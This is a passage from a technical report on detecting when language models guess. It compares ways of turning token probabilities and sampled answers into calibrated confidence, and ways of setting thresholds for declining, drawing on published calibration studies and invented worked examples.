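The product of the token probabilities is only one way to score an answer of several tokens. Another is their geometric mean, which is the exponential of the average logprob. Researchers also use the lowest token probability, or that of the first token alone. All four agree when the answer is a single token, but they can differ widely when it isn't. The probabilities in this table are invented:

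| Answer | Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum | First token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Guessed date (month, day)** | 1/12, 1/30 | 0.003 | 0.053 | 0.033 | 0.083 |
| **Guessed city ("New", " York")** | 0.3, 0.999998 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Guessed university ("University", " of", " Leeds")** | 0.95, 0.99, 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| **Long title, eight tokens** | 0.95 each | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

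Averaging makes the guessed date look more likely to be right than it is. The model has about a 1 in 360 chance of guessing both the month and the day correctly, but the geometric mean is 0.053, or about 1 in 19, because it gives the typical probability of a single token. Any sensible threshold still flags this guess, but a 50% threshold misses the guesses in the next two rows because the geometric mean lifts both above it. Using only the first token is even worse for the university, because "University" is easy to predict and the guess comes later.

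The product can understate the model's confidence in the long title. If the model knows the title and is only choosing how to write it, for example with or without a subtitle, the product of 0.66 is too low and fails a 75% threshold. But if the eight tokens were digits of a reference number, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, 0.66 would be the right figure. The product is therefore better when the doubt at each token is about the fact, as with dates and quantities. When the doubt is about wording, the geometric mean lowers the score less. The minimum is a compromise that works when the model guesses at only one token, but it overstates confidence when the guess has several parts.

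Sneiderman applied five formulas, the four above and the arithmetic mean, to the same multi-token answers. The gap in ECE between the best and worst formula was 0.15 to 0.29, depending on the model. In the post, Sneiderman doesn't say which formula ranked right answers above wrong ones most reliably, which matters more if a researcher is going to recalibrate the scores anyway.

Formulas that use the probabilities of alternative tokens need particular care. Gourabathina and colleagues give one that averages the logprobs of the five likeliest tokens at each position. As printed, it scores uncertain answers higher than confident ones. If the top token has a probability of 0.99 and the other four have 0.0025 each, the average is about −4.8, but if all five have 0.2, it is about −1.6. The formula also gives negative numbers, while the paper's thresholds run from 0.01 to 0.99, so the code used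 in the experiments may differ from the printed formula.

### One answer in several phrasings

The product of an answer's token probabilities is the probability of one exact string. Suppose a model is asked for someone's birthday and assigns 0.35 to "7 March", 0.30 to "March 7" and 0.15 to "the 7th of March". Its confidence in the date is 0.80, but a 75% threshold applied to each string would wrongly mark all three as guesses.

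Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, studied this problem in multiple-choice questions. In their example, a person wants to get into water and the options are "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may put some of its probability on "bath" or "bathtub", which mean much the same as the right option but aren't on the list. Nobody can list every synonym, but the probability outside the listed options limits how much synonyms could change the result. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left over. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that option would reach only 0.45, which is still below 0.55.

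The same limit helps detect guesses. The model's confidence in the whirlpool bath, including its synonyms, must lie between 0.55 and 0.65. The answer therefore counts as a guess under a 75% threshold but not under a 50% threshold, whatever the synonyms are. A researcher needs to look further only if the threshold falls between 0.55 and 0.65.

A prompt can also narrow the range of likely answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues listed the options in the prompt and gave two worked examples. With this prompt, synonyms could have changed the choice of instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, on at most 5% of questions. But listing the options lowered accuracy for some models trained only to predict the next token.

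An open question has no list of options, so researchers use the sampling and grouping by meaning described earlier, and take each group's share of the samples as its probability. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar took this approach in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it in their 2024 work on semantic entropy. With *p*ᵢ as the probability of group *i*, semantic entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Semantic entropy is 0 when every answer means the same thing, and it rises as the answers spread over more meanings. In the birthday example, if one other date had all of the remaining 0.20 probability, the entropy would be 0.50 nats.

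Entropy measures the spread across all the answers, so it isn't always the best way to judge one of them. A model that gives 0.50 to each of two answers has an entropy of 0.69. A model that gives 0.80 to one answer and 0.01 to each of twenty others has a higher entropy, 1.10, although its top answer is much more likely to be right if the probabilities are calibrated. An answer's share of the samples is a simpler measure for deciding whether that answer falls below a threshold.

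In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled replies from models in four families. They used a strong language model to reduce each reply to a short standard answer, then took the share of replies giving the most common answer as the tested model's confidence. They sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's computed token probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature makes likely tokens even likelier and so exaggerates the most common answer's share.

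The shares were reliably well calibrated only when base models, which have had general training on text but no later training as assistants, answered in a word or a sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to how base models learn. If a model gave 70% to its favourite answers and was right on only 60% of them, it could predict its training text better by moving some probability elsewhere, so training should remove the mismatch. This works only if the model can predict which answer it will reach before it starts writing, which is hard when it has to reason its way there. Training as an assistant has a different goal and doesn't guard against the mismatch. Most people use models with that later training, so grouping by meaning doesn't remove the need to recalibrate.

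Grouping can also introduce errors. In the sotorasib example from the start of this report, an inaccurate grouping model might treat KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D as the same answer, and an obvious guess would then be scored as a confident reply. Small samples are also imprecise. If an answer's true share is 75%, its share of ten samples has a standard error of about 14 points, which is too large to place it on one side of a 75% threshold. Sampling also takes more computation as the number of samples grows, which is why Alves and Vermeersch left it out of their comparison.

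One big practical advantage of sampling is that it needs no logprobs, so it can be used on GPT-6 Astra. However, OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting when a model reasons, so developers can't choose the sampling temperature in that case.

### Removing the probability of declining

Suppose a model gives 60% of its probability to declining, 30% to one answer and 10% to all other answers. The answer's logprob is ln(0.3), or −1.20, which looks like a clear guess. But much of the missing probability belongs to "I don't know", which is not a rival answer. To find how strongly the model favours the answer when it does attempt the question, one divides by the probability of an attempt:

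*P*(answer, given an attempt) = *P*(answer) / (1 − *P*(declining)) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75

In logprobs, the answer moves from −1.20 to −0.29, exactly the 75% threshold.

The corrected score is better for comparing an answer with the alternatives. Without the correction, a cautious prompt would make every answer look more like a guess, even if the answers' relative probabilities stayed the same. But a high probability of declining may itself be a sign that the model lacks the knowledge to answer, and the correction removes that information. Keeping both the corrected score and the probability of declining is therefore safer. If, in labelled data, answers with a corrected score of 0.75 are right less often when the probability of declining is high, recalibration can use both numbers.

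The probability of declining is easy to read if the prompt gives the model one fixed way to decline, such as the single word "UNKNOWN" or a fifth option, "E. I don't know". It is harder to read if the model can decline in its own words. Adding up the probabilities of different first tokens doesn't work, because "I" could begin "I don't know" or "I think it was Leeds", and "The" could begin an answer or "The records don't say". Sampling many replies and counting the ones that decline avoids this problem but takes more compute.

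The correction becomes unreliable when the model nearly always declines. If it declines in 98 of 100 samples, the correction depends on only two answers, which might match by luck. A researcher should then instruct the model to guess, though, as discussed earlier, that instruction can change the answer.

### Multiple choice and the chance floor

Multiple-choice questions make several of these steps easier, since the whole answer can be one letter. The usual score is the maximum softmax probability. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

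*P*(token) = exp(logit of the token) / Σ exp(logit of each token in the vocabulary)

The maximum softmax probability is the highest of these at the position where the answer letter appears.

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, had to find the position of the answer letter automatically. They asked the models to answer with a letter followed by a full stop, then searched each reply for the first match, such as "A." or "B.". If there was none, they looked for a letter without a full stop or the text of an option. Searching for "A" alone can also match the English article, but most of their models nearly always followed the requested format.

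When both searches failed, they marked the reply wrong and gave it a confidence of zero. This is harmless if rare, but it would inflate AUROC if it happened often. A wrong answer with zero confidence ranks below every right answer with a positive score, which is how a perfect confidence score would rank it.

If we rescale the probabilities of four answer letters to add up to 1, the largest is at least 0.25, so the model's confidence in its most likely answer can't fall below this chance floor. A threshold of 25% or less therefore never marks any answer as a guess. The same confidence can also reflect very different amounts of knowledge, depending on the number of options. A confidence of 0.30 in one of four options is barely better than blind guessing, while 0.30 in one date out of 365 would mean that the model has strong information. Both are guesses under a 50% threshold, because the definition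 depends only on the chance of being right.

A model that doesn't know the answer may still score well above the floor because it favours one letter. If it gives "A" a probability of 0.8 whenever it doesn't know, its guesses look confident. Asking the question again with the options in a different order reveals this bias, because the high probability stays on "A" instead of moving with the answer to its new letter.

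### Recalibrating on labelled examples

This number measures how strongly the model favors an answer. To turn it into an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, a researcher needs questions with known answers. Together AI points out that 0.7 from one model doesn't mean the same as 0.7 from another, so each model needs its own correction.

A common method is Platt scaling, which fits a curve with two adjustable numbers. In the version that Alves and Vermeersch use, a confidence *c* becomes

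new confidence = σ(*a* × ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)) + *b*)

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The logarithm turns the confidence into log-odds, *a* stretches or shrinks them, *b* shifts them, and σ turns the result back into a probability. The researcher picks the *a* and *b* that make the observed right and wrong marks most probable. If the confidence was already calibrated, the best values are *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which change nothing.

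For an overconfident model, suppose the fit gives *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.5:

| Original confidence | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New confidence** | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

An answer from this model needs an original confidence of about 0.96, or a logprob of −0.04, to pass a 75% threshold. The reference value of −0.29 for that threshold applies only to calibrated scores.

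Binning is a simpler alternative that sorts the labelled answers into groups by confidence and replaces each score with the share correct in its group. Unlike Platt scaling, it doesn't assume a particular shape of curve, so it can follow any pattern in the data, but it needs more examples. If a bin has 50 answers and 75% of them are right, that share has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

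Platt scaling with a positive *a* doesn't change the order of the answers, so it doesn't change the AUROC. After Alves and Vermeersch applied it to eight kinds of confidence score, all eight had an ECE of 0.020 or less, including the model's own written estimate of its confidence, which ranked answers only slightly better than chance.

The labelled examples should contain only answers, not declined replies. If declined replies were coded as errors, the curve would be fitted as though confidence in "I don't know" were confidence in something false. The marking also has to match the intended use. Alves and Vermeersch marked 81% of a set of answers correct when they accepted any of several reference answers, but only 74% when they used a single reference. A curve fitted to the stricter marks would give lower confidences to the same answers.

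### Three ways to set the threshold

Once the confidences are calibrated, the formula in the previous section gives the threshold for any error penalty *L* without further data. Plaut and colleagues note that a calibrated model that answers only above a confidence of 1 − ε has at most an ε chance of being wrong. They also found that most of the 14 chat models they tested were overconfident on multiple-choice questions, so applying the rule to the original probabilities would let through too many errors.

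Choosing the threshold that gives the lowest decision error on labelled data can be done without recalibration. Gourabathina and colleagues try every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 on held-out questions. For each one, they count the right answers it would withhold and the wrong answers it would release, then choose the threshold with the smallest total.

In the running example, any threshold from 0.21 to 0.90 gives 15 errors, because it withholds the 10 right answers to hard questions and releases the 5 wrong answers to easy ones. Releasing everything gives 45 errors and withholding everything gives 55. The 70 thresholds in this range tie because no answer had a confidence between 0.2 and 0.9. Whether a later answer with a confidence of 0.5 is released will therefore depend on how the program happens to break the tie.

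Counting both kinds of mistake equally implicitly assumes that they are equally bad. It gives the same result as a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a threshold of 50% on calibrated scores. To use another penalty, one multiplies the number of released wrong answers by *L* before adding. With *L* = 9, releasing only the easy answers gives a total of 10 + 9 × 5 = 55, the same as withholding everything, which agrees with Policy B's score of 0 at that penalty.

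Plaut and colleagues used only 20 labelled questions to choose the confidence thresholds below which models declined to answer, with penalties of 1 and 2 for a wrong answer. The models scored substantially better than when they answered everything, but with so few labelled questions, one or two unusual ones can move the threshold a long way. Plaut and colleagues also show why good calibration isn't essential for this method. If a model always has a confidence of 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong, it is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.85 separates its answers perfectly.

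Some users know only how many errors they can accept. For them, Alves and Vermeersch choose the lowest threshold at which the released answers reach a target accuracy, such as 95%, and send the remaining answers to a person for review.

A threshold chosen this way tends to perform better on the data used to select it than on new data, because trying many thresholds favours one that did well by chance. Alves and Vermeersch checked for this by choosing each threshold on nine-tenths of their answers and testing it on the rest. One of their trained predictors, set for 97% accuracy, reached only 94.2%, so its error rate was nearly double the intended 3%. High targets also need a lot of data. Even if 100 released answers contain no errors, a researcher can only just be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3%. Risk control methods choose a threshold with this kind of guarantee, but Alves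 and Vermeersch did not use them.

A target error rate applies to the released answers as a group, so individual guesses can still be released. Suppose 90 answers have a calibrated confidence of 0.99 and 10 have 0.2. Releasing all of them gives about 9 expected errors in 100, which meets a 10% target even though ten of the answers are guesses. Detecting guesses as defined here requires a threshold on each answer's own confidence, so the cost-based method fits best. The target method is better for limiting the total number of errors that reach users.

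All three methods assume that future questions resemble the labelled ones. When Alves and Vermeersch applied their best predictor to six new sets of questions without changing its threshold, the accuracy of the released answers fell from 95% to 88%. A change of subject, prompt or model version is therefore a reason to label some new examples and check the threshold again.

### Labelling a reply

In an invented example, a prompt asks for a person's birthday as a day and a month in figures, or "UNKNOWN" if the model doesn't know. The model assigns "UNKNOWN" a probability of 0.60, but on this run it replies 03-07. The token "03" has a probability of 0.02, "07" has 0.15 and the hyphen is near-certain. Their product is 0.003, a logprob of −5.8. The format allows only one phrasing of the date, so no other phrasings need to be grouped with it. Dividing by 0.40, the probability of an attempt, gives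 0.0075.

The curve from the recalibration example turns 0.0075 into 0.05, which is probably too high for such an obscure date. A two-number curve that lowers high scores to correct overconfidence can also raise very low ones. The error doesn't matter here because both scores are far below a 75% threshold, so the reply counts as a guess either way.

The label doesn't require an answer key. If the model had replied "UNKNOWN" on this run, the label would be "declined", regardless of how probable any date was.

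## How well probability thresholds separate guesses from answers

A threshold on token probabilities can flag guesses only if a model gives lower probabilities to answers that are less likely to be right. Plaut and colleagues tested whether chat models do this on multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one letter. The 2024 version of their study covered 14 models, and the version published in 2025 covers 15, ranging from Falcon 7B, a weak open model, to GPT-4o.

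### Multiple-choice questions

The team selected up to 6,000 questions from each of five sets. ARC-Challenge covers school science, MMLU covers academic and professional subjects, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most likely ending to a short description, and in WinoGrande, it picks which of two people or things a sentence refers to. The team put every question to every model in two wordings and recorded the probability the model gave to the answer letter it chose.

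These probabilities were much too high. When the team sorted each model's answers into ten groups by probability, most models had groups with an average probability above 0.95 in which only about 60% of the answers were right. A 90% threshold would release nearly all of those answers. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero, so more accurate models were no better calibrated. The Llama 3.1 models had much smaller calibration errors than the Llama 3.0 models, although their accuracy was similar. Calibration therefore seems to depend on details of training that have little effect on accuracy.

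The probabilities were better at ranking answers. The table gives results for six of the models. Its last two columns show points per hundred questions when a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 2. The first of these columns is for the model answering every question, and the second is for using a threshold that the team chose with 20 labelled questions.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | Answers everything | With threshold |
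|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Falcon 7B** | 29.4% | 0.53 | −111.8 | −5.7 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 56.3% | 0.64 | −31.0 | −5.0 |
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo** | 67.5% | 0.76 | 2.5 | 27.9 |
| **Mixtral 8x7B** | 69.0% | 0.60 | 7.2 | 12.7 |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 80.8% | 0.83 | 42.5 | 52.0 |
| **GPT-4o** | 86.6% | 0.84 | 59.9 | 61.4 |

More accurate models tended to have probabilities that separate right answers from wrong ones better, with a correlation of 0.81 across all 15 models. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's probabilities do this much better than Mixtral 8x7B's, even though the two models are about equally accurate. The threshold therefore raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by about 25 points, compared with 5.5 for Mixtral.

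The threshold helped every model in the table, but Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B still scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question. With a penalty of 1 instead of 2, the threshold barely helped the most accurate models. GPT-4o's score rose from 73.2 to 73.5, and Llama 3.0 70B's stayed at 56.8. At that penalty, declining raises the expected score only when an answer is more likely to be wrong than right, which is uncommon for a model that gets four questions in five right.

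Plaut and colleagues report that 20 labelled questions worked almost as well as half of the data, while 10 worked much worse. Even with 20, the result for a single model is unsteady. A threshold raised the score of the open model SOLAR 10.7B from 1.5 to 9.4 in the 2024 version of the paper, but only from 1.3 to 4.7 in the published version. The most likely reason is that a different set of 20 questions was drawn. The problem is worse for accurate models, because 20 answers from GPT-4o contain fewer than three errors on average, which is very little evidence for choosing a threshold.

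These models date from 2023 and 2024. The trend across them suggests that token probabilities from newer models would rank answers even better, but a correlation among 15 models can't establish that, and part of the correlation comes from lucky guesses, as explained below.

### What post-training does to the probabilities

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Plaut and colleagues compare this with their own results and conclude that post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it. They tested no base models themselves, so they are comparing different models from two studies.

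Moon compared two successive released versions of each of four open models. The first had undergone supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, and the second had also undergone preference training, in which it learns to favour the replies that a judge preferred. Moon gave these versions 500 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of MMLU questions, with the options in four different orders. Preference training raised overconfidence, measured as the average probability of the chosen option minus the accuracy, by an average of 0.093 (95% confidence interval 0.084 to 0.101).

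That narrow interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of models. Two of the four training recipes are nearly the same, so other recipes could give a larger or smaller increase.

A change of this kind can make an old threshold useless even if the model still ranks its answers in the same order. Suppose preference training doubles the log-odds of every answer:

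| Probability before | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability after** | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The order of the answers is the same, so the AUROC is too. But a 75% threshold no longer flags the answer that was at 0.70. To flag the same answers as before, the developer has to raise the threshold to 0.90.

Real distortions are unlikely to be this regular, though some may come close. Moon reports that Kadavath and colleagues found that models looked badly calibrated after preference-based training until the researchers adjusted a single temperature setting, which stretches or shrinks all the differences between options by the same factor. Moon also cites studies in which later training made confidence more or less useful. A developer who updates a model should therefore check both how well the scores rank its answers and where to put the threshold.

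Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation for good calibration in base models also applies to supervised fine-tuning. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both score a model on the probability it gives to example text, which penalizes overconfidence. Preference training instead rewards the model for favouring the better of two replies and has no such penalty.

They compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by a common form of preference training. They again measured confidence as the share of the 50 answers sampled per question that had the most common meaning. The preference-trained version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The comparison covers one family of models, but the result agrees with Moon's, which came from token probabilities instead of sampling.

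Their wider survey covered four question sets and models with up to about 70 billion parameters. Base models giving short answers were well calibrated, even on SimpleQA and even with under a billion parameters. A small base model gets more answers wrong than a large one, but its samples also agree less often, so agreement still tracks accuracy. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence.

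A model can be well calibrated on average and still give contradictory confidences to related answers. If it is 60% confident that someone was born on 7 March, it should be at least 60% confident that the person was born in March. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested for this general kind of consistency and found that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier question 31% of the time. Common methods for reducing calibration error did not remove these contradictions. A recalibrated threshold may therefore give the right error rate over many answers but still flag the easier of two related questions and pass the harder one.

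### Short answers in the model's own words

Alves and Vermeersch compared log probabilities with other confidence scores on answers of more than one token. They tested Gemma 2 2B on 10,705 questions. Of these, 164 were from TruthfulQA and the rest were from SQuAD, where each question comes with a passage that contains the answer. The model got 81% right.

The log probability score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the short answer. The model also stated its confidence along with its answer, and in a separate test it judged a finished answer after writing out a reason. A fourth score came from Laya, a small model built to make yes-or-no decisions. The other two kinds of predictor were trained on tens of thousands of graded answers. One used Gemma's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The other used only the text of the passage,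 question and answer.

The table gives each score's AUROC and the share of answers that could be released using that score while keeping 95% of the released answers correct. The "new sets" are six other reading tests that the predictors were not trained on. Gemma got 65% right on these tests, and the AUROC shown for them is the average over all six.

| | AUROC | AUROC, new sets | Released | Released, new sets |
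|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Predictor reading the hidden state** | 0.88 | 0.82 | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| **Best predictor reading only text** | 0.80 | 0.73 | 22.7% | 0.4% |
| **Log probability of the answer** | 0.80 | 0.73 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| **Laya** | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| **Model judging its finished answer** | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| **Model's stated confidence** | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

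This model's log probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidences, which hardly separated them at all. The stated confidences took only eight different values across all the answers, so there were few places to put a threshold. They still had a lower ECE than the log probabilities, 0.07 against 0.11, because they clustered near the model's overall accuracy. Anyone choosing between the two scores by ECE would therefore pick the less useful one for telling right answers from wrong ones.

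AUROC can mislead too. The best text-only predictor and the log probability both have an AUROC of 0.80, but at 95% accuracy the predictor released nearly 50% more answers than the log probability. AUROC averages over the whole ranking, while the number of answers released at a strict accuracy target depends on how few errors there are among the highest-scoring answers.

On the new sets, log probability still ranked answers fairly well, but a threshold that kept accuracy at 95% released almost no answers. The researchers chose the thresholds for the new sets using those same answers, so this is the best case for log probability. The predictor that used the hidden state did much better, but it needs access to the model's internals and many graded answers.

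This evidence comes from one very small model, and a larger one may be better at assessing its own answers. Egen AI, the consulting company that employs both researchers, funded the study, and the researchers have not released their code. The results are also limited as evidence about guessing from memory, because the model answered from passages. A low probability may reflect uncertainty about where in the passage the answer began and ended rather than a missing fact.

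### Wrong answers that pass the threshold

A threshold can make two kinds of error: it can release a wrong answer that has a high probability, or flag a right answer that has a low one. The rate of the first error can be estimated from Alves and Vermeersch's figures for SQuAD and TruthfulQA. For example, when a threshold on log probability released 71.8% of all answers and 90% of those were right, about 7.2% of all answers were both wrong and released. Since 19% of all answers were wrong, the threshold released about 38% of the wrong answers.

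| | Share of wrong answers released | Share of right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| **Log probability, 90% accuracy** | 38% | 20% |
| **Log probability, 95% accuracy** | 4% | 82% |
| **Hidden state, 90% accuracy** | 45% | 5% |
| **Hidden state, 95% accuracy** | 16% | 27% |

Raising the accuracy target from 90% to 95% halves the error rate allowed among released answers. With log probabilities, meeting the higher target means withholding most of the right answers, because wrong answers are mixed in with right ones almost to the top of the probability ranking. Even among the 15% of answers with the highest probabilities, about one in twenty was wrong.

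Some of these high-probability errors are mistaken beliefs, and others may be guesses whose probabilities are inflated by post-training. A threshold can't distinguish the two. Recalibration can change how the errors are labeled, but it can't separate them from right answers with similar probabilities. In the groups that Plaut and colleagues describe, with probabilities above 0.95 and 60% accuracy, recalibration would lower every answer's probability to about 0.60. A 75% threshold would then flag the whole group, including the 60% that were right.

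Post-training may also increase the number of confident errors. Moon cites a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues in which these errors became more common over the successive training stages of the open model Tulu 3.

How to correct a model's mistaken belief depends on whether the model has also learned the right answer, as in the cases Simhi and colleagues found. If it has, rephrasing the question may produce that answer. If not, the model needs an outside source.

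TruthfulQA should be a hard test for a threshold, because its wrong options are common misconceptions that a model may have learned from its training text. On the 164 questions that Alves and Vermeersch used, the hidden-state predictor's AUROC was only 0.62, far below its 0.88 overall. With so few questions, the true figure could be from about 0.53 to 0.70. Their version of the test accepts several options as correct, so a model choosing at random would be right about 45% of the time. Many of the right answers may therefore be lucky guesses, which would lower the AUROC even without the misconceptions.

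The larger test in the 2024 version of Plaut and colleagues' study shows a much smaller difference. The average AUROC was 0.67 on TruthfulQA and 0.69 on MMLU, where the wrong options are not chosen to match popular misconceptions. So for chat models in general, errors on misconception questions were only slightly harder to detect than other errors. Either most errors on misconception questions did not reflect firmly held beliefs, or confident errors are about as common on ordinary questions, and we can't determine which from the AUROC.

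### Right answers that the threshold flags

A model may give a correct answer a low probability because it splits the probability between that answer and another that is just as good. For example, John Lennon's Rolls-Royce was on show at the same exhibition in 2014 and 2015, and a model asked for the year might give each a probability of 0.5. Either answer would then look like a guess and fail a 75% threshold, although both are correct. Plaut and colleagues used multiple-choice questions partly to avoid this problem, since a low probability on an open question can mean either that there are several good answers or that the model has none.

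Multiple-choice questions can still be ambiguous. In a WinoGrande example given by Plaut and colleagues, Neil tells Craig that he has to look after the child that day because one of them did it last time, and the model has to say which one. The answer depends on whether "he" is Neil or Craig, which some people would find unclear. A model can therefore reasonably split its probability between the names. The threshold then flags the model's answer even if it matches the key, although more knowledge would not have raised the model's confidence.

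Variation in wording has a similar effect even when the fact is not in doubt. In SQuAD, different people marked the answer in the same passage, and Alves and Vermeersch count an average of 1.7 distinct reference answers per question in the part they used for testing. If people word the same answer differently, we can expect a model to spread its probability over those wordings too. Adding up the probabilities of the different phrasings, as described in the previous section, corrects for this when a researcher can find them all.

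Nakkiran and colleagues found a third case in which right answers had low agreement. When they asked base models to work through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, step by step, the most common answer was almost always correct but had only a modest share of the samples. The attempts that went wrong ended in many different answers. Suppose 50 attempts give the right answer 25 times and no other answer more than 3 times. A 75% threshold would flag the right answer as a guess, even though it is far more common than any other. Recalibration can fix this case, because answers with a 50% share would nearly always be right in the labelled data.

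### Models that reason before answering

The same study bears on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. As noted earlier, the final answer in such a reply may get a high probability only because it follows from the reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so it must be 7 March", the model will almost certainly write "7 March" next, however weak the grounds for it were. The probability of the answer given the question alone is

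*P*(answer) = Σ *P*(reasoning) × *P*(answer, given that reasoning)

where the sum runs over all the lines of reasoning the model might have written. The final token's logprob supplies only the last factor, and only for the one line of reasoning that the model happened to write.

Suppose a model's reasoning leads to 7 March 40% of the time, 15 June 35% and 1 January 25%, and the model then writes the date it reached with a probability of 0.99. The date in every reply has a logprob of about −0.01, which passes any threshold in ordinary use. But across replies, the probability of 7 March, the most likely date, is only about 0.40, so that answer is a guess under a 50% threshold if the model's probabilities are calibrated.

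This follows from how the models generate text, but there is little direct evidence on how often it happens. Plaut and colleagues could not test the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini because OpenAI did not provide their token probabilities. Alves and Vermeersch had the model write its short answer before its detailed one, so their log probabilities don't show the effect of reasoning either. The current restrictions on GPT-6 log probabilities also make the test difficult on OpenAI's newest models.

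Sampling complete replies avoids reading the final token, because each sample includes a new line of reasoning. The share of samples that reach an answer estimates the whole sum, but that share may still not be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made calibration poor on mathematics. Base models were underconfident, as in the GSM8K example. Post-trained models were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2, which consists mainly of competition-level problems.

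This fits their view that good calibration depends on a model being able to predict its own answer before it starts writing. To test this, they trained small add-ons for several base models to predict, from the question alone, how each model's answers would be distributed. The models whose answers were easier to predict this way were better calibrated. On this account, reasoning leads to answers the model could not have foreseen, which is why it both helps with hard problems and weakens calibration.

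Reasoning may do less harm on factual questions, where a model can often predict immediately which answer it will give. No combination of model and answer style was underconfident on either factual set, TriviaQA or SimpleQA, so the main risk when trying to catch guesses on factual questions is overconfidence. A developer should recalibrate the sample shares for the reasoning setting in use rather than reuse a correction fitted to direct answers.

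### Predicting errors and detecting guesses

Nearly all the AUROC figures above measure how well a score predicts whether an answer is correct. This differs from detecting guesses, because some guesses are right and some wrong answers are mistaken beliefs. In the running example, a threshold of 50% separates guesses from other answers perfectly, with all 50 guesses below it and all 50 other answers above it. Yet the AUROC for predicting correctness is only 0.85, because ten of the guesses are right and five of the other answers are mistaken beliefs.

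Lucky guesses alone can lower AUROC a great deal when there are few options. Suppose a model either knows an answer or picks blindly among *m* options, and has no mistaken beliefs. If its accuracy is *a*, the share of questions it knows is

*k* = (*a* − 1/*m*) / (1 − 1/*m*)

Now suppose a score takes one value for every known answer and a lower value for every guess. A right answer that the model knew always outranks a wrong one, and a right answer that it guessed always ties. The AUROC is therefore

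(*k* + (*a* − *k*)/2) / *a* = (*a* + *k*) / 2*a*

The table applies this to the average accuracies in the 2024 version of Plaut and colleagues' study.

| | Options | Accuracy | Known | AUROC of a perfect guess detector | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WinoGrande** | 2 | 59.3% | 19% | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| **MMLU** | 4 | 54.4% | 39% | 0.86 | 0.69 |

WinoGrande had by far the lowest AUROC of the five sets. Plaut and colleagues suggest this is because its writers designed the questions to trick a model. Another reason is that its questions have only two options, so half of all blind guesses are right. Even a perfect guess detector would therefore score only about 0.66 under this simple model. The measured figures are lower than those for a perfect detector in both rows, so lucky guesses can't account for all of the shortfall.

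More accurate models rank their answers better, but the formula implies that some of this correlation between accuracy and AUROC would appear even if every model were equally good at detecting its own guesses. If all the questions had four options, a perfect guess detector would have an AUROC of about 0.60 for Falcon 7B and 0.97 for GPT-4o, because most of Falcon's right answers would be lucky guesses. AUROC alone is therefore not enough to compare how well two models with very different accuracies detect their own guesses.

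A score can also predict errors well without measuring guesses. Alves and Vermeersch's text-only predictors had no access to Gemma's probabilities or hidden states, yet they matched the log probability's AUROC of 0.80. They could have learned, for instance, that certain kinds of question tend to produce wrong answers. They would give the same answer the same score whether it came from knowledge or a lucky guess. Training on correctness labels even encourages mistakes about guessing, because the labels count a lucky guess as a success and a mistaken belief as a failure.

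For many purposes, the distinction between guesses and answers doesn't matter. Someone who wants fewer false answers to reach users is better served by the score that predicts errors best, and the hidden-state predictor has a real advantage there. The distinction matters when measuring what a model has learned or judging whether it should have declined, because a lucky guess is then a failure that can't be detected with an answer key.

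### Evidence that an answer was a guess

To test a guess detector properly, a researcher needs answers known to be guesses for reasons other than their low probability or their being wrong. An obvious first step is to repeat the question. *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests first asking a simple related question to check that the model knows the subject, then asking the main question several times to see how much the answers vary. In its small test, the variation predicted average accuracy to within 3.6%. The post describes this work as exploratory, and average accuracy gives little evidence of whether any one answer was a guess.

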